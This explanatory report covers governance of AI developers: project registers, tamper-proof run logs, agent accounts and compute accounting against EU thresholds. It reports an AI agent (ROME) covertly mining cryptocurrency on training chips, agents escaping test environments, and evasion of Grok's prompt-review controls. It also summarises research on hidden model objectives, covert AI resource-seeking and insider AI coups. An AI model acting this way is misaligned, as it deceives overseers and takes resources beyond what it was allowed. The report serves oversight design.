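The same selection is more dangerous in a safety test. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test by luck. If a team runs the test on 27 equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^27, or about 94 percent. A reviewer who receives only the passing result would reasonably find it reassuring, but cannot interpret it without knowing how many versions the team tested.

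### Changes to a running product

A developer can change how a model behaves without training it. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. One person can edit it in a few minutes without using extra chips, so compute records won't show the change. If the edit bypasses review, there is also no record that a second person agreed to it.

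This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owned xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help, and that Musk was not involved. Users could find the edit because xAI deliberately let them see Grok's instructions, and the company reversed it as soon as they pointed it out.

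On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI publicly blamed an unauthorised modification that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

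By Babuschkin's account, an employee made the February change without asking. In May, someone got around an existing review process, which suggests that the process relied on people choosing to follow it. xAI did not publicly identify the person or explain the motive, and outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. A published log naming the approver of each edit would be stronger evidence than a statement written afterwards.

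### Haste, ambiguity and concealment

The same gap in a record can result from haste, disagreement or concealment. People in a hurry may knowingly skip part of what a rule requires, or rush a test. When a rule is ambiguous, people can disagree in good faith about whether it applies. Concealment requires someone to withhold or falsify information that they know a colleague or reviewer should have.

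OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in spring 2024 was hasty but fairly open, at least by the company's own account. A representative said, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that the safety team saw in April that time would be tight. The team agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already been tested. The team also did practice runs and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This may not have left enough time to understand the results, but the people responsible knew about the shortage and had decided in advance what to do about it.

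The February change to Grok looks like an employee acting alone under a weak rule. The Indian test probably combined haste with ambiguity, though the failure to tell OpenAI's directors is closer to concealment. If Murati's testimony about the lawyers is right, that case involved a false statement to a colleague, though no court has ruled on this. The second Grok incident is the clearest case of someone evading a control, but the public knows the least about it.

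As far as the public record shows, none of these cases came to light through a routine check. Users noticed Grok's behaviour, outside researchers counted Meta's variants, and an employee's remark alerted OpenAI's director. More recently, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such incidents are. They over-represent products with many users, where odd behaviour attracts attention, and provide very little evidence about models that stay inside a company.

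### What a few insiders could hide

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case of deliberate concealment. It argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. In the past, such a group needed soldiers, officials and experts, many of whom could refuse to help or could warn others. If AI systems can do most of that work, the group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

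They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone, and if that model helps build its successors, the hidden loyalty could spread to them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and direct them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. The last two depend on the failures described above, namely a model whose training nobody else examined and a use of compute that nobody else could see.

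That use might look small. At a company with 500,000 chips, one percent is 5,000 chips, which supply 3.6 million chip-hours in 30 days. Using the earlier assumptions to convert chip-hours to FLOP, a rough estimate is 5.2 × 10^24 operations, about half of the EU's threshold for a high-impact model. Insiders who only want to run an existing model need no training run, and their work would be mixed in with the ordinary inference of thousands of colleagues. Senior insiders might also be able to edit the log.

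The full scenario is highly speculative. It assumes that AI will outperform leading human experts in military, political and technical work, that one group will get well ahead of its rivals, and that nobody with the power to resist will notice in time. No one is known to have tried it. If several developers have models of similar strength, exclusive access is much less valuable. A company's employees would also have to miss or tolerate a lot of odd activity by their leaders.

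Parts of the argument have stronger evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. The study used a single model, and the teams knew there was something to find, so detection in practice could be much harder. Still, it shows that people can train a hidden aim into a model, and it suggests that investigators are more likely to find one if they have the training data.

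Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies accumulating power through internal systems that outsiders can't see. They also consider AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals and gain resources while helping with research, without even the company's leaders knowing. They note that there is no public evidence either way on whether companies currently apply their internal systems with little scrutiny, which seems the right level of confidence. An insider takeover in any given year is probably very unlikely, but the records that would expose one are mostly the same as those needed to find a forgotten side project, so a company has reason to keep them even if it considers a takeover unlikely.

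### The case for unapproved work

Management researchers call unapproved research "bootlegging". Employees start these projects on their own initiative, without official support and usually without their managers' knowledge. They intend the work to benefit the company, so the term excludes theft and private business. Many managers tolerate the practice, and some are proud of products that began this way.

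In *Going Underground* (2014), Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal provide the best-known statistical evidence. They surveyed research staff at a large, established company and found that those who did more bootleg work tended to have higher innovative performance. They think this is probably because bootleggers can explore unfamiliar ground and delay others' judgment of a half-formed idea. The benefit was greater in units where colleagues also bootlegged and in units where innovative performance was already high. It was smaller while the company was making its research process more formal.

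This is a reason to be careful with new procedures, but it doesn't prove that secrecy produces innovation. Talented researchers may be more inclined to bootleg and better at getting away with it. Criscuolo and colleagues examined the direction of cause and effect, but a survey at one company can't rule out this explanation as an experiment could. *Bootlegging and Path Dependency* (Augsdorfer, 2005) also casts doubt on the idea that bootlegging produces radical innovation, because the projects in that study mostly stayed close to what their companies already did and led to incremental improvements, seldom to radical ones.

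Some of the argument for bootlegging applies well to AI developers. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) argues that employees are more likely to defy an order to drop an idea when a company encourages more new ideas than it has the resources to pursue. A lab that is short of chips fits that description well. Its managers will reject some proposals that deserved a try, and a researcher with 64 idle chips and a free weekend can find out which ones. If every small test needed a committee's approval, the company would run fewer tests, and staff would have a strong incentive to describe new work as part of an approved project.

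However, these studies measured innovation and did not count accidents or misuse, and AI models carry different risks. An unapproved adhesive or engine part stays in the laboratory until someone decides to manufacture it, whereas colleagues can copy an unapproved model and use it the same day. The potential harm also depends little on the size of the project, since a weekend of inexpensive further training may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. A general finding that bootlegging benefits employers therefore can't justify leaving AI models unrecorded.

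Recording side projects may not remove the benefits of bootlegging. Criscuolo and colleagues attribute those benefits to freedom to explore and a delay before anyone judges the idea. A short entry giving a project's name, purpose and file location preserves both, provided that managers don't treat it as an invitation to cancel the project. Researchers will believe that only if they see odd and unpromising projects continue after being listed. If a company used the list to find chips to reclaim, researchers would soon stop listing most of their projects.

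## Registering projects and models, and logging who runs what

A company keeps track of its projects mainly through two records, a project register and a run log. The register is a single list of the company's projects and models, which staff fill in before work starts. They have to enter each project's purpose and approvals themselves because no machine can observe them. Software records each computing job in the run log while the work is going on, so the log shows what people and programs actually did. A project number that appears in both records links each job to its entry in the register.

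### What needs its own entry

A workable definition of a project is work with one purpose, one owner and one budget. Twenty runs that test the same idea then count as one project. By a low estimate, GPT-4.5 used as much compute as 18,750 small experiments. At twenty runs per project, those experiments would need about 940 entries. If each entry took ten minutes, staff would spend about 156 hours on them, compared with 3,125 hours if every run needed its own entry. Both figures are small next to 86.4 million chip-hours, but researchers would resent having to describe every run and would probably start pasting in old descriptions.

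Models are harder to count because a training run saves many intermediate versions and engineers copy the finished model for many reasons. Banks have a similar problem with the models they use for lending and risk. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, publishes guidance from 2011 that counts any variation warranting its own validation as a separate model, cross-referenced with the other variations.

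An AI developer needs a new registry entry for a model whenever earlier test results may no longer hold. Further training always requires one. An exact copy on another disk doesn't, though the existing entry should list where the copy is. A compressed copy that runs faster is a borderline case because it usually behaves like the original, but nobody knows whether its safeguards still work until someone tests them. An intermediate version that engineers keep only to restart a crashed run can stay in that run's entry until someone uses it for something else.

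Edits to a system prompt belong in the registry entry as dated versions. A team that tests 27 variants of a model needs 27 lines, which software can create automatically. If a model is trained constantly, as Hoeschele described at OpenAI, it is never finished and ready to register. One solution is to give a snapshot a version number whenever anyone outside the training team gets to use it.

Every run should have an entry, but how much of it a team must fill in can reasonably depend on the size of the run.

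### A sample entry

Suppose the researcher who retrained a model over a weekend to find security flaws had registered the work first. The company calls the original model Alder 3 and the new one Alder 3-S. Alder 3-S is a fine-tuned copy, meaning the researcher trained Alder 3 further on a narrower set of data.

| Field | Original model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number and name | M-0212, Alder 3 | M-0349, Alder 3-S |
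| Project | P-031, general assistant | P-118, software security |
| Owner | R. Okafor, product research | L. Brandt, security research |
| Purpose | Answer questions and write code for staff and customers | Find flaws in the company's own software before release |
| Parent model | None | M-0212, version of 3 March |
| Training data | General collection, version 14 | 40,000 reports of past flaws, version 2 |
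| Budget | 7,000,000 chip-hours | 25,000 chip-hours |
| Compute used | 6,900,000 chip-hours, 9.94 × 10^24 FLOP | 24,576 chip-hours, 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Approvals | Training, staff use and release, each with a name and date | Training: Brandt's manager, 7 May. Staff use: none yet |
| Tests | Full set, passed 20 March | Short security test, 13 May: much stronger than M-0212. Full set outstanding |
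| Who can run it | All staff and customers | Brandt and two testers |
| Files | Storage A | Storage C |
| End date | Review on 1 March next year | Delete or renew by 30 June |

If Brandt had only added a note to the entry for Alder 3, a colleague might have assumed that "passed" and "all staff" also applied to the copy, which doesn't inherit the original's test results. The words "none yet" also help, because they show that nobody has given approval, rather than that somebody forgot to record it.

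If staff discover a fault in Alder 3's training data, they can use the parent field to find all of the model's descendants. They can also use the field to add up the compute along a chain of models. Alder 3 took slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the copy brings the total to about 9.97 × 10^24. Another weekend of training on top of the copy would bring it to 1.0007 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Lawyers may disagree about which of these operations count, but staff need the parent field to see that they should consult them.

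### Opening, changing and closing an entry

Any researcher should be able to open an entry in a few minutes without asking permission. Each new entry could come with a small allowance, say 2,000 chip-hours, and a budget holder would have to approve anything more. The entry needs only the owner, purpose, parent model and file location at first, and the team can complete the other fields when more people want to use the result. This keeps most of the freedom that makes bootlegging productive.

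In the register, the owner should describe the work, testers should enter their own results, and software should fill in the compute used. Approvers, such as lawyers, should record their own approvals so that nobody has to rely on a colleague's account of what they said. Nobody should be able to delete anything. Corrections should be added as new dated lines, and the old values should stay readable.

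The owner must be one person, because a team can dissolve. When an owner leaves the company or changes roles, the entry can pass automatically to that person's manager until the manager names a successor. This rule matters most for models built by temporary task forces.

Closing an entry takes more care than opening one. A second person should confirm that the files have been archived or deleted, that nobody can still run the model, and that no job is using the project number. The 2011 bank guidance included retired models only if the retirement was recent, but an AI developer has reason to keep closed entries permanently, since a retired model may be the parent of several current ones. Most of this work starts when a project's end date passes. The project number then stops working, and somebody has to renew the project or close it.

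### What existing standards ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its provision Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. NIST's accompanying playbook describes an inventory as an organised database that may include documentation, incident plans, links to source code and contact details for the people involved. It recommends making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. Staff should be able to find out quickly when a model was last refreshed or how many models are in service.

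NIST prefers an inventory of every system but accepts, as a minimum, one that covers high-risk systems and those used in high-stakes settings. That minimum may be enough for a hospital that buys its software, but it works badly for a frontier developer, which often learns that a model is high-risk only by testing it, and testers can't test a model they don't know about. The playbook's list of suggested inventory contents also omits the budget, the parent model and the people who can run the system. NIST is updating the framework, so this could change.

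ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives resources more attention. A NIST comparison based on the standard's final draft matches Govern 1.6 with ISO headings for data, tooling, systems and computing, and human resources. A company that follows both documents would describe its compute as well as its models. But it could probably document in full that a model depends on a certain cluster without recording which team used the cluster at a given time.

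US bank supervisors used to have the most detailed rules. Under the FDIC text of their 2011 guidance, banks were expected to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, but a specific party had to maintain one for the whole firm. The suggested fields included the model's purpose, restrictions on use, inputs, underlying components (including other models), exceptions to policy, dates of past and planned validation, and the names of those responsible. Model owners had to identify new or changed models promptly, and internal auditors were to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

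The supervisors replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers inventories in a single paragraph. It calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and says an effective one should hold enough information to understand the risks. It doesn't list fields or include a rule about variations. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the supervisor of national banks, adds that the agencies plan to request information about how banks use AI.

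The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, issued on 4 November 2026, on what it calls "Super Intelligence", the current US government term for AI. The framework, which is also not binding, suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts text (OCC, 2026). According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is for, who or what may invoke it, and which data and systems it may reach. The bank's inventory may link those limits to the agent's owner, origin and degree of autonomy.

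For a frontier developer, the 2011 text is probably still the best template, even though the supervisors have withdrawn it, and the OCC's suggestions on agents are a sensible addition. Both are written for organisations that mainly use models, where the usual danger is a bad decision based on a model's output. An AI developer also needs a tally of the chip-hours that went into each model and a list of everyone who can copy its files, neither of which the bank inventories or NIST's playbook calls for.

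### No number, no job

Staff keep a register up to date if they need an entry in it to get chips. The simplest way to arrange this is to have the cluster's scheduling software reject any job without a valid project number.

When someone submits a job, the scheduler looks up the number. It checks that the entry is open, that the person is on the project's list, that the end date has not passed and that enough budget remains. If any check fails, the job does not start. Otherwise the scheduler logs the number, the user, the version of the code, the model the job starts from, the chips and the start time. When the job ends, the scheduler adds the end time and a fingerprint of every model file the job saved.

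A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string. If a checker finds an unfamiliar model on a disk, they can look up its fingerprint in the log to find the job that produced it, and from there the project and its owner. Someone could defeat this search by making a trivial change to the file, but a fingerprint that matches nothing in the log is a good reason to ask where the file came from.

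The rule needs an exception for engineers whose urgent jobs fail overnight. An emergency number could work for 24 hours, cover up to 5,000 chip-hours and notify a manager. Without one, staff will share any project number that works. They may do so anyway, and if a third of all jobs are logged under "general research", the log will be complete but of little use. Sending each project's owner a weekly list of its jobs helps, since owners will check it for jobs they don't recognize.

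The scheduler can only block jobs on machines it controls. Researchers log in to some machines directly, and a team may rent chips through a separate cloud account. The company has to close these routes or log them another way. Comparing the log with the cloud bill will show whether it has missed any.

Staff can use a finished model without submitting a job, since it may run on a shared server that answers requests from hundreds of colleagues. The server should therefore record the account, model version and project number for each request. Deciding whether to keep the text of the requests is harder, because it would be the most informative part of the log for an investigator but the most intrusive for staff. A company could reasonably keep the text longer for restricted models and AI agents than for everyday use.

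### Keeping logs where staff cannot edit them

Disagreement about what happened inside a cluster can lead to a long legal dispute, as it did at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In November 2024, the company sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It alleged that Tian had tampered with a research project's code that June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) reported that a court treated the matter as a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan. An appeal was still pending in October 2026.

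The parties disagree even on how long the interference lasted. Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that it amounted to stopping another intern's jobs about five times in about ten days, and denied attacking the underlying system. ByteDance's claim covers two months. In a report responding to the podcast, former colleagues dated the first incident to March 2024 and the last to 30 July, when, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), they caught Tian in the act.

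The colleagues' report is one side's account. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (iFeng, 2026) found that two of the report's three named witnesses were joint first authors of one of the projects in question. This supports the report's authenticity more than its individual claims.

If the colleagues are right, the interference went unexplained for months because it looked like ordinary bad luck, with the same code running one day and failing another. In the first project, training recovered only when the project lead downloaded a fresh copy of a component from the internet. A later check found that someone had altered the copy on the team's shared storage. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) adds that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until the end of July. The colleagues also allege that the scripts they found could change a file and then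 restore its old modification date.

An ordinary job log would have shown that jobs failed, but not why. A file's modification date is weak evidence because anyone with sufficient permissions on the machine can change the date. Two records kept on another system would have been much more useful. A list of fingerprints for shared files, checked before each run, would probably have exposed the altered component at the next run. A log of every command that needed administrator rights could have identified the account behind the change.

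Better logs would also have helped establish the damage, because ByteDance could have calculated the loss from the chips and hours used in each failed run. Fortune (2024) described social media posts that put the loss at up to $10 million, and the company has called figures of that order seriously exaggerated.

To protect a log, the company can copy each entry within seconds to a separate system with different administrators, who can add entries but not change them. It can also chain the entries together:

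fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing a log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should store the latest fingerprint each day where that person can't alter it, such as with an outside firm. The fingerprints protect only entries that reach the log, so an alarm should sound when a machine stops sending entries.

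Companies also need to keep logs until any disputes that involve them are over. The ByteDance appeal was still open 31 months after the first incident that the colleagues describe, and Murati testified in 2026 about a disputed approval from 2023. A company that deleted its logs after a year would have had none to offer in either case. It seems reasonable to keep job records for five years after a model is retired, and to stop deletion automatically when a dispute begins. Storage is no obstacle, since the records of 18,750 jobs take up less than 40 megabytes at two kilobytes each. Full transcripts of AI agents' actions are far larger, so a company may want to keep the routine ones for only a year.

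### Jobs started by AI agents

An AI agent needs its own account. If it works under a researcher's user name, no one can tell from the log whether the researcher or the agent started a job. The account should have a responsible human, a project, a spending limit and an end date, and it should stop working if that person leaves.

The limit has to cover everything the agent starts. Suppose an agent may use 1,000 chip-hours and starts five more agents, each of which starts another five. If every new agent receives its own limit of 1,000, the 31 agents can use 31,000 chip-hours without breaking a rule. If they all draw on the first agent's allowance, the total cannot exceed 1,000. The scheduler also needs to reserve the chip-hours each job is expected to use before the job starts, or several agents could claim the same remaining hours at once. An agent may ask for a higher limit, but only a human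 should be able to grant it.

Naming a responsible human achieves little if that person is responsible for 300 agents and has no time to check their work. The OCC's framework, in Morrison Foerster's summary, distinguishes a human who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Most research agents will be monitored, because approving each step would cancel out the time they save. The company therefore has to give the monitor a readable record and a way to stop the work.

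*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a small version of such a set-up. The researchers recorded every program, message and game event, and could pause or stop the run from a live dashboard. An agent called the Observer monitored the session for cheating, and people read a sample of the logs. Neither the Observer nor the people found any cheating. Having software read everything while people read a sample is probably the only practical arrangement for runs that last more than a day. However, the Observer could have the same blind spots as the agents it watches. The game was also easy to control, because the agents' in-game programs could not write files or start other processes.

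ROME is an AI agent developed by a team that Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes as affiliated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team's first warning of a problem came early one morning, when a cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. The researchers suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and training records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that it had initiated the relevant steps. Among other things, it had used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

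A project register and a job log would have missed the mining, because the training job presumably had permission to run and was using the right chips. A spending limit wouldn't have helped either, because the mining used capacity the team had already reserved. The firewall detected the problem, and the agent's own records made it possible to identify the source. The two sets of records could be matched only by time, which works if the clocks agree and few episodes overlap. Tagging network traffic with the job's number would be more reliable. The matching records are good evidence of which agent acted, but weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that the behaviour emerged as a side effect of training.

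Reconstructing events is even harder when an agent reaches someone else's computers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments. The owner of an affected system may see only an internet address and a time, and has to rely on the developer to identify the test, the model version and the person in charge. Each test should therefore have its own entry in the register, with a list of the networks that the agent may contact. Software can then flag any other connection, whatever the agent was trying to do. A developer may still not disclose what it detects, as when OpenAI stayed silent for months about the German wiki site.

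### Restricted entries

A complete register would be very useful to a thief because it lists the company's best models, where their files are and which weaknesses the testers found. Someone trying to steal Alder 3-S would learn from its entry that only three people can run it, and could focus on deceiving or bribing one of them.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the same tension for auditors, whose access to logs and code improves their work but adds to the security risk. The options they list include tiers of access, a controlled room for the most sensitive material, and limits on how long and how fast someone can read. All of these would work for a register. The company can also store file locations in a separate system, log everyone who opens an entry, and raise an alarm when one account opens, say,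 900 entries in an hour.

The register can show all staff that a secret project exists, who owns it and how much compute it has used, but show its purpose and test results only to a short list of people. That list should include at least one reviewer from outside the project. A reviewer who finds a code name in the cluster's log can then look up the full entry, even if most colleagues can't.

Executives may be tempted to restrict anything awkward. The company could discourage this by requiring a second person to agree to each restriction, letting restrictions lapse after six months, and showing everyone the combined compute of all restricted projects. If that total rose from 5 percent of the company's chip-hours to 30 percent, staff and directors could ask why without knowing what any of the projects were. This also makes the insider scenario harder to carry out, because a group that can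 hide only the description of its work still has to explain why it is using 5,000 chips.

Sometimes the amount of compute must be kept secret, because a competitor's informant who saw an entry with 50,000 chips would learn that a major training run had begun. The company could show staff only the combined figure and give the project's exact figure to reviewers and auditors. The project would still have a number, and some people outside it would still know its true size.

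## Measuring compute and matching it to projects

The run log shows how many chips each job used and for how long. A company has to convert those chip-hours into FLOP to find out whether a training run has reached a legal threshold, and compare them with the chip-hours it paid for to find out whether the log is complete. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide what to count and to explain the hours that don't match.

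### Two ways to estimate a training run

One estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the units of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running the token through the model takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

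The other estimate uses the same hardware formula that converts chip-hours to FLOP:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Suppose the company trains this model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the chips run at 40 percent of that peak. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. That is 33 million chip-hours, which cost about $67 million at $2 each.

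These numbers are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the pre-training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s.

A company can make the parameter-based estimate before training begins, because the estimate needs only the planned sizes of the model and its training data. The hardware-based estimate needs measured utilisation, because a guess can be badly wrong. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range of utilisation for language models. An auditor who knew only that 20,000 chips had run for 69 days could place the total anywhere between 2.4 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

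In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. One of the Commission's examples, an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on an older type of chip, shows how much an assumption can matter. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the Commission calculates about 10^23 FLOP, which is also the level it uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. At 40 percent, the result would be 8.6 × 10^22, just below that level.

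Outsiders use whichever method they have evidence for. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but used estimated FLOP for OpenAI's other models. Its range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer has the inputs for both methods and can get a much narrower range by using both.

### Why the two estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference that size can put the estimates on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25, as when one is 9 × 10^24 and the other is 1.26 × 10^25. The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.06 × 10^25 in this example. That gives a regulator a single number, but a company with full access to its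 own records should find out why the estimates disagree.

Sometimes the parameter count is wrong. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. If the model with 400 billion parameters used 40 billion for each token, its training would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the threshold. Someone who entered the full 400 billion would report nearly five times the threshold.

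The formula also undercounts when a model trains on long documents, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. In a standard design, these comparisons add a share of roughly

context length ÷ (12 × width)

where context length is the number of tokens the model reads at once, and width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. With a width of 16,384, a context of 8,192 tokens adds 4 percent, but a context of 131,072 tokens adds 67 percent. The Commission's guidelines include a test for when this extra work is negligible, but the test compares context length with the total number of parameters. Practically every language model would pass, so a company that trains on long documents shouldn't rely on it.

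A much larger error can arise when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A formula that covers only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. The same problem occurs, usually to a lesser degree, with language models that learn by attempting problems and receiving a score.

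Hardware-based estimates can also be wrong if they use the peak speed for the wrong number format. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. An engineer who combines the utilisation of an 8-bit run with the chip's 16-bit peak will therefore report half the true figure. Hardware measurements also include work that chips repeat after a crash, which the parameter formula leaves out.

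Close agreement between the estimates can be misleading too. Engineers often work out utilisation from the number of tokens the run processes each second:

share of peak = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

Putting this share into the hardware formula gives back 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two estimates will match even if the parameter count is wrong. For an independent check, the company needs a utilisation figure from the counters on the chips.

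### One quarter's accounts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 of the chips described above. Over a 90-day quarter, they provide 216 million chip-hours. The company should take this total from its bills and its list of installed machines. If it took the total from the scheduler, any machine outside the scheduler's control would be missing from both sides of the comparison, so the accounts would balance despite the omission.

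| Use | Chip-hours | Share | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 33 million | 15% | Run log |
| Experiments | 90 million | 42% | Run log |
| Serving customers | 60 million | 28% | Server log |
| Idle or in maintenance | 20 million | 9% | Scheduler and repair records |
| Unattributed | 13 million | 6% | None |
| Total | 216 million | 100% | Bills and machine list |

Unattributed compute is compute that the company paid for but that no record ties to a project, to idle time or to maintenance. At $2 per chip-hour, the 13 million unattributed chip-hours cost $26 million out of $432 million. At 40 percent of peak speed, they amount to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold, and even at 22 percent they would be enough to train a model above it. A busy finance department might still accept the discrepancy, because it is only 6 percent of the total cost.

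A run that just reaches the threshold, at about 6.9 million chip-hours, would use 3.2 percent of this company's quarterly chip-hours but only 0.32 percent at a company with a million chips. A percentage tolerance therefore lets larger models go undetected as the company grows. It is better to set the tolerance at a fixed number of chip-hours, perhaps 1 million per quarter, however many chips the company has.

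More frequent reconciliation also makes a hidden run easier to see. On 10,000 chips, a threshold-sized run takes up 3.2 percent of the quarter's compute but 10 percent of the compute in each full week it runs. The people involved will also remember last week's work better than work from two months ago.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers estimate how much compute each customer uses, and points out that a customer's total is an upper bound on any single unknown job. The same reasoning works inside a company, where a run using only unattributed compute could have taken at most 13 million chip-hours. This limit holds only if the other rows are right. A run would not add to the unattributed total if it used machines that the scheduler lists as idle, or if somebody logged it as "general research". Power use is a good check on the idle figure, because a chip in training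 draws far more electricity than an idle one.

### Tracing the missing chip-hours

Most gaps probably have ordinary explanations, so it makes sense to check those first. Suppose the cloud provider delivered 4,000 of the chips 30 days late but charged for the full quarter. Delivery records then account for 2.9 million of the 13 million chip-hours, and the company can ask for a refund. Another 2.4 million come from a job on 5,000 chips that began 20 days before the end of the quarter and is still running, because the scheduler adds up a job's hours only when it finishes. Researchers log in directly to a further 1,000 chips, and the team that maintains those chips can say which projects used their 2.2 million hours.

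The checker can now sort the remaining chip-hours, about 5.6 million, by machine and by day. Short gaps scattered across the cluster suggest crashes and restarts, while a block of neighbouring machines that stayed busy day and night for weeks looks like a training run. Suppose 5.3 million of the hours come from 4,096 chips that were busy for 54 days.

The machines' login records should show which account started the work, and storage records should show where its files were saved. Large models are hard to hide on a disk because, at two bytes per parameter, one with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes. The files' fingerprints may match an entry in the register, and the checker can ask the account's owner for an explanation. If the records are gone or the account belonged to a departed employee, the checker should report the block as unexplained rather than assign it to the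 project that seems most likely.

The 54 days of work come to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. But if that compute went into further training of a model like Alder 3, which already had 9.94 × 10^24, the total would be about 1.76 × 10^25, which is above it. The checker therefore can't close the case without knowing which model the run started from.

That leaves about 250,000 chip-hours, or 0.1 percent of the quarter's total. Few companies would spend much time on them, but they are enough for ten runs like the weekend job that produced Alder 3-S. Reconciliation can catch large unrecorded models but not small ones, so the company has to control small ones by refusing chips to jobs without a project number.

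### What counts towards a model's total

A company needs one set of accounts for its chips and another for its models. The chip accounts count each chip-hour once, whether or not it contributed to a model. A model's total also includes the compute used to train the models it was built from. Suppose a company trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and turns it into three products, each with another 10^24. Each product has a total of 4.1 × 10^25. Adding the three gives 1.23 × 10^26, although the company used only 4.3 × 10^25, because the base model is counted three times. The sum of the models' totals therefore can't be reconciled with the cloud bill.

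People also disagree about what to count in a model's total compute. The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but lists several exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes a broader count that includes everything the developer used while developing the final system. Developers could claim exemptions, but would have to justify them in an itemised report.

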